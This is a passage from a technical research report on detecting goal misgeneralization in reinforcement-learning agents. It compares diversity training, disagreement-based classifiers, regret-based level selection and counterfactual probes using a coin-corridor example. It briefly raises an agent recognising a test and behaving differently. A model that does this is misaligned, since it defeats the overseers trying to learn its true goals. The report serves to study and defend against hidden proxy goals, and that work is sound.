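How much the margin helps depends on how much pursuing a goal reduces training performance. A goal that doesn't reduce it is allowed even when ε = 0, but a policy pursuing that goal may behave exactly like one with the intended goal. A goal that reduces performance by more than ε is excluded. The margin therefore adds only goals that reduce performance by some amount up to ε.

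Even when these policies are admitted, the search may not find or keep them. Zahavy and colleagues confirmed that a looser margin permits more diversity, but it also permits more detours and odd gaits. As the two-lane example showed, a search that rewards visible differences will favor a policy that takes a second lane over one with a second goal. In the corridor, where there is no discounting, a policy can also pause or retrace its steps without losing reward, so the search can find many differences that don't reflect a different goal.

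Another argument for diverse behavior is that it should help with new goals. Zahavy and colleagues point out that if policies visit states and actions with different frequencies, some reward functions will give one policy a higher return than another. This is because return is the sum of each state-action pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it. A diverse set therefore gives the designer real choices if they later change the reward. However, when *a* = 0, A and B have the same visit frequencies in training, so their returns there are equal under every reward function.

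A better descriptor could solve part of the problem. Suppose the designer records the agent's average final distance from the coin, counting only levels with the coin on the left. The corridor is 2 units long, so A scores 0 and B scores 2, and a quality-diversity search would put them in different cells. (Averaged over all levels at *a* = 0.01, the difference would be only 0.02.) This works if some training levels have the coin on the left and the search runs enough episodes to sample them.

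To choose this descriptor, though, the designer must already suspect that the coin's position matters. It would then usually be simpler to put the coin on the left more often, since moving it in 2 percent of levels was enough in CoinRun. The descriptor is more useful to someone who wants to keep both policies for comparison, or who has recorded some unusual levels and can't generate more.

A descriptor based on speed could also separate the policies by luck, even when the coin never moves, if those that pursue the coin slow down near the end of a level and those that pursue the wall do not. A and B would then behave differently in training, so the proposition about identical trajectories would not apply. But the designer could not tell from training alone that this difference reflected different goals, because two policies with the same goal can also move at different speeds. Zahavy and colleagues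 found that the choice of features can greatly affect the kind of diversity a search produces. They used joint positions and velocities, which are natural features for finding new gaits but don't include the position of a coin.

### Diversity training in 2026

Researchers now apply these methods to agents built on language models, often to help them explore. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model writes a strategy in words before it acts, and the training encourages strategies that differ from earlier ones. This helps the agent find successful action sequences it would otherwise rarely try. The strategies are different ways to succeed at the same task.

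*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* comes closer to SMERL's original purpose, because it includes tests in changed environments. The agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation, and the descriptor records how often it visits each location. During training, the method samples several trajectories for the same task and gives more credit to those that differ most from the rest. On a task to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the comparison agent and the diversity-trained agent both succeeded every time, but the comparison agent took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while the diversity-trained agent used three different routes.

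The tests used 15 tasks in which the agent could find a suitable object in either of two kinds of location. In one condition the user told the agent to avoid a location, and in the other the location was unavailable.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Diversity training |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.2 percent | 97.5 percent |
| User forbids a location | 77.1 percent | 85.4 percent |
| Location unavailable | 77.9 percent | 85.4 percent |

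The gains are useful, but each figure comes from one training run per method, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The changes affected where the agent could look, not what it had to fetch or where it had to put it. The tests again only blocked routes and did not set two goals in conflict.

In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) train a small population of policies to behave differently from one another. They measured behavior by foot contacts for simulated robots and by features such as the player's position for Atari games. On four robot tasks, their method matched or beat established quality-diversity algorithms on a combined score for quality and diversity. In the submarine game Seaquest, every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five runs of the new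 method in the same environment, the best policy worked just below the surface and outscored all the independently trained ones.

Hedayatian and colleagues also trained groups of five language models to solve mathematics problems in different styles, measured by their use of code, explicit checking, mathematical notation and formatting. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with independent training. A classifier could identify which member of a group had written a solution about 80 percent of the time. For independently trained groups, the figure was 41 percent with one base model and 53 percent with the other. They acknowledge that the differences were mostly in presentation rather than strategy.

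None of their main experiments put two goals in conflict, and the formula for the repulsion shows why the method could not separate A from B when *a* = 0. If b₁ and b₂ are the descriptors of two policies, the push on the first policy is proportional to

exp(−‖b₁ − b₂‖² / ℓ²) · (b₁ − b₂),

where ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches. The push is strongest at a moderate distance and shrinks to zero as the descriptors become equal, as those of A and B are.

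## The case for held-out environments

A single level with the coin on the left is enough to tell A from B, even if no training level had a coin there. So it seems natural to compare policies by what they do in held-out environments, which are whole levels not used in training. This idea is most developed in supervised learning, where a program learns from labeled examples.

### Two classifiers that fit the same labels

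Suppose that in a set of labeled photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background would both get every label right. More photographs of the same kind would not help anyone choose between them, but one labeled photograph of a cow in a desert would. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to introduce DivDis, a method that first finds both classifiers and then picks one.

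They begin with a counterpart of the near-optimal policies, the set of classifiers whose average loss L (the penalty for wrong predictions) on the training distribution is at most ε:

F^ε = { f : L(f) ≤ ε }.

When ε is small, the members of this set make nearly the same predictions on the training distribution. Lee and colleagues compare them on a second collection of inputs, called target data, from the situations where the classifier will be used. In the example, the target data would include some cows on sand, but nobody has to identify those pictures.

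DivDis then works as follows.

1. Build a network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions.
2. Train every head to predict the labels in the training data.
3. At the same time, train each pair of heads to make statistically independent predictions on the target data.
4. Rank the target inputs by how much the heads disagree about them, and ask a person to label the few at the top.
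5. Keep the head that gets most of those labels right.

Steps 2 and 3 minimize one combined loss:

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

The second sum runs over pairs of heads, and I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between their predictions on the target data. The third term measures how far each head's overall mix of labels is from an expected mix p(y), which stops a head from giving every target input the same label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

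Penalizing mutual information between heads discourages one head from using the same feature as another and always giving the opposite answer, because its answers would be perfectly predictable from the other head's. Rewarding disagreement directly would be simpler, but it would reward such a head for disagreeing on every target input.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. They removed every training picture whose bird and background did not match, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four bird-background combinations.

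| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0 percent |
| Two independently trained networks, with labels used to pick the better one | 36.0 percent |
| Random guessing | 50.0 percent |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4 percent |

The result for independently trained networks suggests that repeating a training run may not be enough to find a second goal. Both networks probably learned to rely on the background, so there was no good classifier to select using the labels.

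DivDis also needed few labels. With four, it beat two other methods that used 128. Its gains on medical images were smaller. In detecting tumors in images from an unfamiliar hospital, DivDis reached 90.4 percent accuracy, compared with 86.7 percent for the best other method. In a task to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, many patients already had a chest drain, which revealed the diagnosis. For patients without a drain, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect rose from 0.717 to 0.737.

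The number of heads also matters. In one test, each image combined four smaller pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. Four heads did better than two, but even with four, the best accuracy on the hardest picture was only 53.4 percent, where chance is 50. Such a method can therefore miss a solution even when the target data would reveal it.

### Training one classifier to disagree with another

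Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their classifiers one at a time. The first, h₁, learns in the ordinary way. The second minimizes

L(h₂) + α A(h₁, h₂),

where α is a weight and A measures agreement on unlabeled inputs from outside the training distribution. When there are two possible labels, the agreement on one input is

A = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ),

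where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in parentheses is the probability of getting two different labels if each classifier's label were drawn at random from its predicted probabilities.

They prove that this works in a simple case where color and shape both match the label throughout training and h₁ uses color. If the unlabeled inputs include some where color and shape indicate different labels, h₂ learns to use shape. This is because there are only two labels, so disagreeing with color on those inputs means agreeing with shape. The proof depends on having such inputs.

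The choice of unlabeled inputs made a large difference in experiments. One task joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck and tested whether a classifier could use the vehicle when the digit became uninformative. Ordinary training scored 50.0 percent, which is chance. The new method scored 73.3 percent when its unlabeled inputs came from the test distribution, but only 58.0 percent when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats, in place of the vehicles.

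Pagliardini and colleagues also point out that the method can fail when recognizing that an input comes from the unlabeled set is easier than learning a second feature. In that case, h₂ can use membership in that set as a shortcut and disagree with h₁ without learning anything useful.

### The same recipe for policies

To adapt this recipe to reinforcement learning, replace the labeled data with the training distribution Λ and the target data with a set H of held-out levels. A search for K policies would then

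maximize Σ E[ d(P_θ(πᵢ), P_θ(πⱼ)) ], subject to V(πᵢ; Λ) ≥ V* − ε for every i.

The sum is over pairs of policies, and the average is over levels θ in H. P_θ(π) is the distribution of trajectories that π produces in level θ, d measures the difference between two such distributions, and V* is the best average return in training. The search does not use rewards from H, just as DivDis does not use target labels to train its heads. Afterwards, a person watches the policies in the level where they differ most and says which one did the right thing.

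In the corridor example, suppose H contains one level with the coin on the left, and the right half of the corridor has two lanes. When the coin is on the right, A and A′ take different lanes to reach it, while B goes right wherever the coin is.

| Pair | Goals | Mutual information in training (*a* = 0) | Mutual information in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | different | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A and A′ | the same | 1 bit | 0 bits |

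The ranking reverses because A and A′ both go left by the only available route. If the left half also had two lanes, differences in route would reappear in H, and the search would need a measure that ignores route, such as one that records only where each episode ends.

This search adjusts the policies until they behave differently in H, so H is held out only from the task reward. A fair test of the result requires other levels that the search never used.

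It is unclear whether anyone has run exactly this search. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no earlier work applying this kind of diversification to reinforcement learning. Their CoinRun experiment comes close, but it diversified reward functions instead of policies. A person only had to compare two images, one typical of each candidate reward, to choose between the two candidates, and this choice gave the agent a single bit of information about the intended goal.

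Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent without using the person's choice. This "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidates, and it got the coin in 65.42 percent of test levels, almost exactly halfway between the scores of the standard agent and the agent trained on the chosen candidate. So keeping both candidates helped even before anyone had chosen between them, at least in this one game.

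### Finding levels that separate two goals

The recipe assumes that the set H already exists. In CoinRun, the researchers could easily construct H because they already suspected that the coin's position mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether an algorithm could find distinguishing levels without being given the proxy goal.

In symbols, let R be the intended goal and R̃ the proxy. A level θ is non-distinguishing if

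argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ),

and C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has V^R(π; θ) < max V^R − C.

Some levels that meet the second definition are of little use for comparing policies. If walls cut off the corner of a maze, every policy is optimal for the proxy goal of reaching the corner, including policies that avoid the cheese. The level counts as distinguishing, but knowing that a policy has the proxy goal doesn't help predict what it will do there.

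Their first theorem, discussed earlier as a danger of loose margins, shows that a policy with the proxy goal can be within ε of the best training return if distinguishing levels make up a fraction *a* ≤ ε of training. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the highest possible return, in distinguishing levels, so its average return in training is within *a* of the best.

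Their remedy replaces return with regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

G(π; θ) = max V^R(·; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

Instead of maximizing average return over one fixed distribution, training now minimizes the largest expected regret over all distributions of levels. The second theorem states that if a policy comes within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, then for every deployment distribution Λ′ over those levels

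V^R(π; Λ′) ≥ max V^R(·; Λ′) − ε.

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has an expected regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

In the corridor at *a* = 0.01, B has an average regret of 0.01, well within a 5 percent margin. Its worst-case regret is 1, because an algorithm that searches for high regret can choose levels that all have the coin on the left.

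Training on levels with low return would not have the same effect, because an impossible level has a low return for every policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this. In one of their maze games, mazes with unreachable cheese filled about 80 percent of the algorithm's store of levels under most training distributions, compared with about 18 percent of the levels produced by the ordinary generator. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary levels. An impossible level has zero regret, so selecting levels for high regret does not favor it.

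The guarantee assumes ideal training and covers only the levels the algorithm can choose from. It also weakens when the agent cannot see the whole level.

### Results in three maze games

In each game, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls.

- Cheese in the Corner rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese. The proxy is reaching the top-left corner, where the cheese lies in non-distinguishing levels.
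- Cheese on a Dish also rewards reaching the cheese, but the proxy is reaching the dish, which ends the episode. The agent's input contains six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which makes the proxy easier to learn.
- Keys and Chests rewards opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a policy that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them.

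Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training levels. Random sampling, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed distribution. Prioritized level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL does the same and also makes small edits to stored levels, keeping the edited copies with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could change details such as walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

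Computing regret requires the best possible return in a level. The practical version estimated this as the highest return the agent had achieved there. For comparison, an exact version used a separate program to solve each maze.

Random sampling needed about 1 percent distinguishing levels in Cheese on a Dish and about 10 percent in the other two games. The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked at 1 percent and some at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

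Exact regret is rarely available in practice, though, and the estimate used in its place failed badly in Keys and Chests. When chests were scarce, the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, so its best past return was well below what was possible. The estimated regret was therefore too low in the levels that training needed, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

More training only partly made up for the lack of better levels. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing, random sampling gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even after 1.5 billion steps, it did not perform as well as most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

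The thresholds also depend on the network's input. When the input gave the dish's position once instead of six times, every method was fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. The figures of 1 and 10 percent are therefore specific to these games and networks.

### Training one goal or keeping them all

Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to produce a policy with the intended goal, whereas goal-level enumeration is meant to keep a policy for every goal that fits the training behavior. Regret-based training would remove B as soon as it found a level with the coin on the left, so by itself it would not keep a policy for every such goal.

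The two approaches also need different information. Regret-based training needs a correct reward in every new level, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in these unusual levels. A designer who has a reliable reward for those levels should probably train on them. Enumeration is more useful when nobody can specify the correct reward but someone could recognize the right behavior. It also suits a researcher who wants to know what other goals the original training would have allowed.

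Part of the regret method could still be useful for enumeration. Given two candidate goals R₁ and R₂, with a policy for each, an algorithm could search for the level θ that maximizes

G₁(π₂; θ) + G₂(π₁; θ),

where G₁ is regret under R₁ and G₂ is regret under R₂. In such a level, each policy does badly by the other's standard. If R₁ rewards reaching the coin and R₂ rewards reaching the right end, the sum is 0 for a corridor with the coin on the right and 2 for one with the coin on the left. Nobody would have to know which goal was intended. But both goals would have to be on the list already, and the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not include a search of this kind.

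### Telling another goal from incompetence

One objection is that policies can behave differently in held-out levels without having different goals. For example, a policy C might go to the coin when the coin is on the right and turn in circles when the coin is on the left. C is perfect in training and differs from both A and B in H, so the search described above would favor it. Pagliardini and colleagues warned about this shortcut. Selecting for statistical independence, as DivDis does, would not rule it out either, because random behavior is independent of everything.

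The obvious reply is to require competence. Shiroshita, Maruyama and colleagues (2020), in *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, did this when they built a varied set of simulated drivers. They first discarded drivers whose success rate was below a threshold. Then they measured the distance between two drivers as

D(π, π′) = average of d(τ(π), τ(π′)) over scenarios where both succeed,

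where τ(π) is the path that a driver takes and success means reaching a destination in time without a collision. This removes differences that arise only because one driver crashed.

The rule works for drivers who all have the same task, but it would hide a difference in goals. If success means reaching the coin, the only levels where both A and B succeed are those with the coin on the right, and they behave identically there. The measured distance between them would be zero no matter how many levels in the test had the coin on the left.

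Competence therefore has to be relative to a policy's own goal. Given a list of candidate goals R₁, R₂ and so on, a search could keep a policy π only if

G_k(π; H) ≤ δ for at least one candidate R_k,

where δ is a small margin and G_k is average regret under R_k. A passes as a policy that seeks the coin and B passes as one that seeks the right end, while C fails on both.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check when they scored their agents by the proxy reward. In Keys and Chests, where the proxy was hard to define exactly, they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. Since distinguishing levels have only three chests, a mouse with more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

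The list of candidate goals has to exclude trivial ones. Every policy is optimal under a reward that is the same everywhere, so every policy would pass if that reward were on the list. A policy can also satisfy a sensible goal by accident. In the CoinRun experiment of Armstrong and colleagues, a crude policy that only moved right got more than half of the coins, so a useful threshold has to be well above that rate.

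A policy will look incompetent if it pursues a goal that the designers didn't list. C, for example, might be circling something they never thought of as a goal. One test is to run C in new levels and see whether a single hypothesis about its goal predicts what it does there. A real goal, unlike noise, should produce a pattern that carries over to these levels. How many levels this takes is a separate question, and the test could fail if a policy can recognize it and behave differently.

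### Features that nobody varied

Held-out levels can reveal a difference only if they vary something that the policies respond to differently. Moving the coin in CoinRun did not show whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, so Koch and colleagues had to make the wall permeable to find out. Kumar and colleagues' complaint about varied training environments also applies to held-out ones, since someone has to specify each kind of variation.

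An algorithm that edits levels can do part of this work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared several sets of edits for ACCEL. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels and the edits could not create any, ACCEL had none to amplify. When the edits could move the cheese anywhere in the maze, or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL found distinguishing levels by itself and could then prevent goal misgeneralization even at *a* = 0.

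This is an advantage because the designer no longer has to guess which feature the policy relies on. But someone still had to write the edit that moves the cheese. If every maze had gray walls and no edit could change their color, the search would never find a policy that went to the cheese only in gray mazes.

Even a feature that does vary may not vary enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined the cheese to a square region around the corner during training, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Random sampling gave low returns for every size of region, and regret-based training solved the problem only in some cases. In CoinRun, by contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that coins in the last fifth of each level were enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents still failed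 at certain positions, so a policy can pass at many positions and fail at another one nearby.

Richer simulators, including learned models that generate whole environments, would allow more kinds of edits. However, the further a level is from anything in training, the more likely a policy's response to it is to be meaningless, the concern Bettini and colleagues raised about unfamiliar observations. A new level also tends to change several things at once. If both the walls and the coin have moved, and two policies now take different paths, the comparison does not show which change they are responding to.

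## The case for counterfactual probes

A counterfactual probe changes one feature of a situation and keeps the rest fixed. The analyst runs the policy with and without the change, using the same random numbers both times, so any difference in behavior must come from that feature.

A probe can begin in any state, even one that no policy would reach by itself, whereas a policy plays a held-out level from the start. In the corridor at *a* = 0, for example, the analyst can pause an episode when the agent is two steps from the coin, move the coin to the left end, and let the episode continue. Policy A then turns around, while policy B keeps going right. Some tests are both held-out environments and probes, such as the copies of one maze in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved only the cheese.

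### Does the agent follow the floor or the pill?

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes six small experiments on agents in grid worlds. The simulator can rewind an episode, change its state and run it forward again. The researchers changed only the environment and the agents' movements, not the networks' activations.

One experiment used a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. A "narrow" agent trained only in mazes where the floor type always matched the pill's position, so it could succeed by following either the floor or the pill. A "broad" agent trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill position.

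Let T be the arm the agent chooses, R the arm with the pill, and F the type of floor. The probability that an observer sees the agent go left when the pill is on the left is

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left),

where the sum runs over the two floors. If the experimenter places the pill on the left regardless of the floor, written do(R = left), the probability becomes

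P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f).

The two sums differ only in their last factor. In the narrow agent's usual mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first sum has only one nonzero term. In the second sum, each floor has a weight of one half. An agent that ignores the pill should therefore reach it about half the time.

| Situation | Agent's choice | Narrow agent | Broad agent |
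|---|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, observed | left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, observed | right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Experimenter puts pill on the left | left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Experimenter puts pill on the right | right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Experimenter sets one floor | arm paired with that floor | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Experimenter sets the other floor | arm paired with that floor | 0.987 | 0.497 |

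The two agents look almost the same until someone intervenes. Moving the pill from one arm to the other changes the narrow agent's probability of going left by about 1 percentage point, while changing the floor changes it by about 98 points. For the broad agent, these effects are reversed.

Déletang and colleagues could see that the floor matched the pill, so they knew what to edit. They point out that moving the pill is enough to show that something is wrong, but finding the feature the agent relies on can be much harder.

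### Weighing rival explanations

In another experiment, a blue agent and a red agent step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random, and the other copies it except for a random move 10 percent of the time. An observer cannot tell which one leads by watching them, because the pattern of matching moves would be the same either way.

Déletang and colleagues therefore push the red agent to the left and use Bayes' rule:

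P(blue leads | push, blue's move) ∝ P(blue leads) × P(blue's move | push, blue leads).

If blue leads, the push doesn't affect it, and it goes left with probability 0.5. If red leads, blue copies the push about 90 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, if blue goes left after a push to the left, the probability that blue is leading falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36. If blue goes right, that probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. The published figures, which use probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, are 0.361 and 0.823. One push is weak evidence, but if blue copied five pushes in a row, the probability that red is leading would be about 95 percent.

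The same calculation works for A and B. Suppose the analyst gives each a probability of 50 percent and allows for a wrong turn 1 percent of the time. Watching the policy at *a* = 0 leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the analyst moves the coin to the left and the policy follows it, the probability of A rises to 99 percent.

However, this figure depends on which hypotheses the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a policy that goes to any object in the corridor, coin or not. The result is just as likely under this policy as under A. If all three policies start with equal probability, the coin goal and the object goal each end up just below 50 percent. An analyst who never thought of the object goal would still report 99 percent for the coin goal.

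Déletang and colleagues also conclude that, to discover what drives an agent, analysts must first propose several hypotheses and then choose manipulations for which those hypotheses make different predictions. They call this the main challenge of their method because it takes ingenuity and a lot of labor, and they say it is unclear how to automate it.

Déletang and colleagues also show how a list of goals can help when nobody can run a probe. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, then used both as a reference for an unknown agent that had a choice of colors. After they saw the unknown agent take one red pill, the probability that it preferred red was 0.996, and the probability that it would also have taken red if a different gate had been open was 0.992. They could tell the two goals apart only because the reference group contained both goals and both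 pills were within reach. They warn that such claims have no basis without a suitable reference group.

### Comparing actions on chosen states

A diversity search could build probes into its measure of difference. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, represent a policy by its actions in a chosen list of states:

φ(π) = (π(· | s₁), π(· | s₂), …, π(· | sₙ)).

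The proposition about identical training trajectories does not apply to this measure if the list includes states outside training. If the list includes every state in a finite environment, two policies have the same φ only if they are identical.

The similarity between two policies is

k = exp(−‖φ₁ − φ₂‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets the scale. The diversity of a group is the determinant of the table of all its pairwise similarities. For two policies, the table has 1s on the diagonal and k elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 − k². In a larger group, the determinant is zero whenever two members act alike in every listed state, however different the others are. An average of pairwise distances lacks this property, because a search can raise it by pushing two clusters of near-duplicates further apart.

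In the corridor with two lanes, we can represent right as (1, 0), left as (−1, 0), up as (0, 1) and down as (0, −1), and set ℓ = 1. The fork is just to the right of the starting point. With the coin on the right, A and B take the same action in every state, so k = 1 and their diversity is zero. If we add one conflict state, with the agent at the starting point and the coin on the left, A goes left and B goes right there. The squared distance is then 4, so k = e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and the diversity is 1 − e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.98.

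A′, which has the same goal as A but takes the lower lane, differs from A only at the fork.

| States on the list | Diversity of A and B | Diversity of A and A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Training states | 0 | 0.98 |
| Training states and one conflict state | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The conflict state alone | 0.98 | 0 |

After the analyst adds the conflict state, a difference in goal counts as much as a difference in route. To make the goal count for more, the analyst has to leave out states where only the route differs.

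In one version of their algorithm, Parker-Holder and colleagues used 20 states drawn at random from those the policies had visited in the previous iteration. In the other, they used the states in the current batch of training data. Neither version used conflict states, and both would give A and B a diversity of zero at *a* = 0. They also found that the number of states and the way of choosing them had little effect on performance. But they measured performance by reward on the training task, which A and B earn equally, so the choice of states could still matter for detecting goals.

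### Changing the environment before training

The probes described so far change a situation after training has fixed the policy. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) consider a stronger counterfactual, asking whether the policy would have been different if its actions had led to different outcomes during training. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to block a pipe perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not have been a different size if the pipe had been wider.

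In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If q falls to 0.1, or if p falls to 0.25, the two chances swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will then go left.

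The experimenter can also test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese.

The test requires that the mouse have a chance to adapt, but most trained policies do not change after training. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the whole process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but in general not the policy it produces. They treat a thermostat similarly, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Testing an ordinary trained policy this way means retraining it in each altered environment.

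However, retraining does not tell A from B. Suppose the same training process at *a* = 0 produces A in one run and B in another. If the designers retrain with the coin always on the left, both runs should produce policies that go left. This would show that the process responds to the location of the reward, but it would not show which goal either original policy had. The theorem behind Kenton and colleagues' method also assumes that an agent always chooses the same policy among equally good ones, so it excludes cases where chance decides between A and B.

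The test is more informative when designers do not know what their training process responds to. Kenton and colleagues describe a recommender that scores its suggestions with a model of the user. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to influence users' opinions. But if the model is fitted to past clicks, a change in how users react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the policy the system learns. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the system may be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

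### Scoring a candidate goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed something is instead of asking whether it is an agent. A policy is goal-directed toward a utility function (what this report has called a reward function) to the extent that assuming the policy optimizes that function helps predict its actions.

For a candidate utility function U, they consider a family of policies π_β that favor better actions more strongly as β increases, and choose at random when β = 0. The score is

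MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ],

where n is the number of actions available and the sum runs over the decisions in an episode. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

An analyst with a list of goals can calculate a score for each. The scores below are for a corridor where the agent chooses once between left and right.

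| Coin's position | A, coin goal | A, right-end goal | B, coin goal | B, right-end goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On each side half the time | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Testing only levels with the coin on the left would be a mistake. All four scores would again be 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for reliably avoiding something as for reliably seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives avoidance a negative score, which would solve this.

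They did not test policies with conflicting goals in this way. They acknowledge that their measure covers behavior only on the distribution where the policy runs, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

Without a list of goals, the method searches a class of utility functions and takes the highest score. This can show that the policy behaves as if it had some goal, but the best-scoring function may not be the one used in training. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for a grid world with a goal area four squares long. The policy scored 18.9 under the actual reward and 35.4 under a utility function that a neural network had learned. It always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better.

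The score can also favor a means over an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the policy scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Kenton and colleagues' test, which cuts the link between the two outcomes, is better suited to telling the means from the end.

### What the methods require

| Method | What the analyst needs | Retraining | What it can show about A and B |
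|---|---|---|---|
| Déletang and colleagues | A simulator and a list of hypotheses | None for the policy under test | Which listed goal fits, if the coin moves |
| Parker-Holder and colleagues | A list of states that includes a conflict | None to compare finished policies | That they act differently, without identifying their goals |
| Kenton and colleagues | Control over the environment's rules | For each altered environment, if the policy is frozen | What the training process adapts to |
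| MacDermott and colleagues | Ability to run policies in the environment, and a choice of outcomes to measure | None | Which listed goal fits, on a suitable mix of levels; without a list, that some goal fits |

### States that a policy cannot handle

Some edits are impossible, such as changing the agent's distance from the coin while keeping both of their positions fixed. Déletang and colleagues note that an analyst who wants to intervene freely should choose logically independent variables.

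Other edits are possible but put the policy in situations it can't handle competently. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in a square room where the reward was always in the southern part. The agent collected the reward 98.6 percent of the time in the south, 71.1 percent in the west, 50.7 percent in the east and 23.0 percent in the north. This gradual decline suggests that the agent was seeking the reward but became less competent further from familiar positions. Someone who tested only the north might conclude that it wasn't seeking the reward.

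Parker-Holder and colleagues' measure does not prevent this. A policy that freezes in the conflict state, written as (0, 0), has a diversity of 0.63 from A, even though its freezing is no evidence of another goal.

The T-maze experiment suggests that recombining familiar features is a partial solution. The narrow agent had seen both floors and both pill positions in training, so only the combinations were new. It still went to the arm that matched the floor about 99 percent of the time, which is hard to explain as confusion. This can't be done in the corridor at *a* = 0, where the coin has never been on the left.

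### Goals that depend on combinations

Changing one feature at a time can miss a goal that depends on two. For example, a policy might go right when the coin is on the left and the walls are blue, and go to the coin otherwise. If every training level had gray walls and a coin on the right, this policy would behave exactly like A in tests that move only the coin or change only the wall color.

Averaging can also hide the fact that an agent's choice depends on two features together. Suppose an agent in the T-maze goes toward the pill on grass and away from it on sand. If the experimenter sets the pill's position and averages over floors, the agent reaches the pill half the time. Setting the floor and averaging over pill positions also gives one half. The agent would seem to ignore both features, though it uses both every time. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by reporting all four combinations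 separately.

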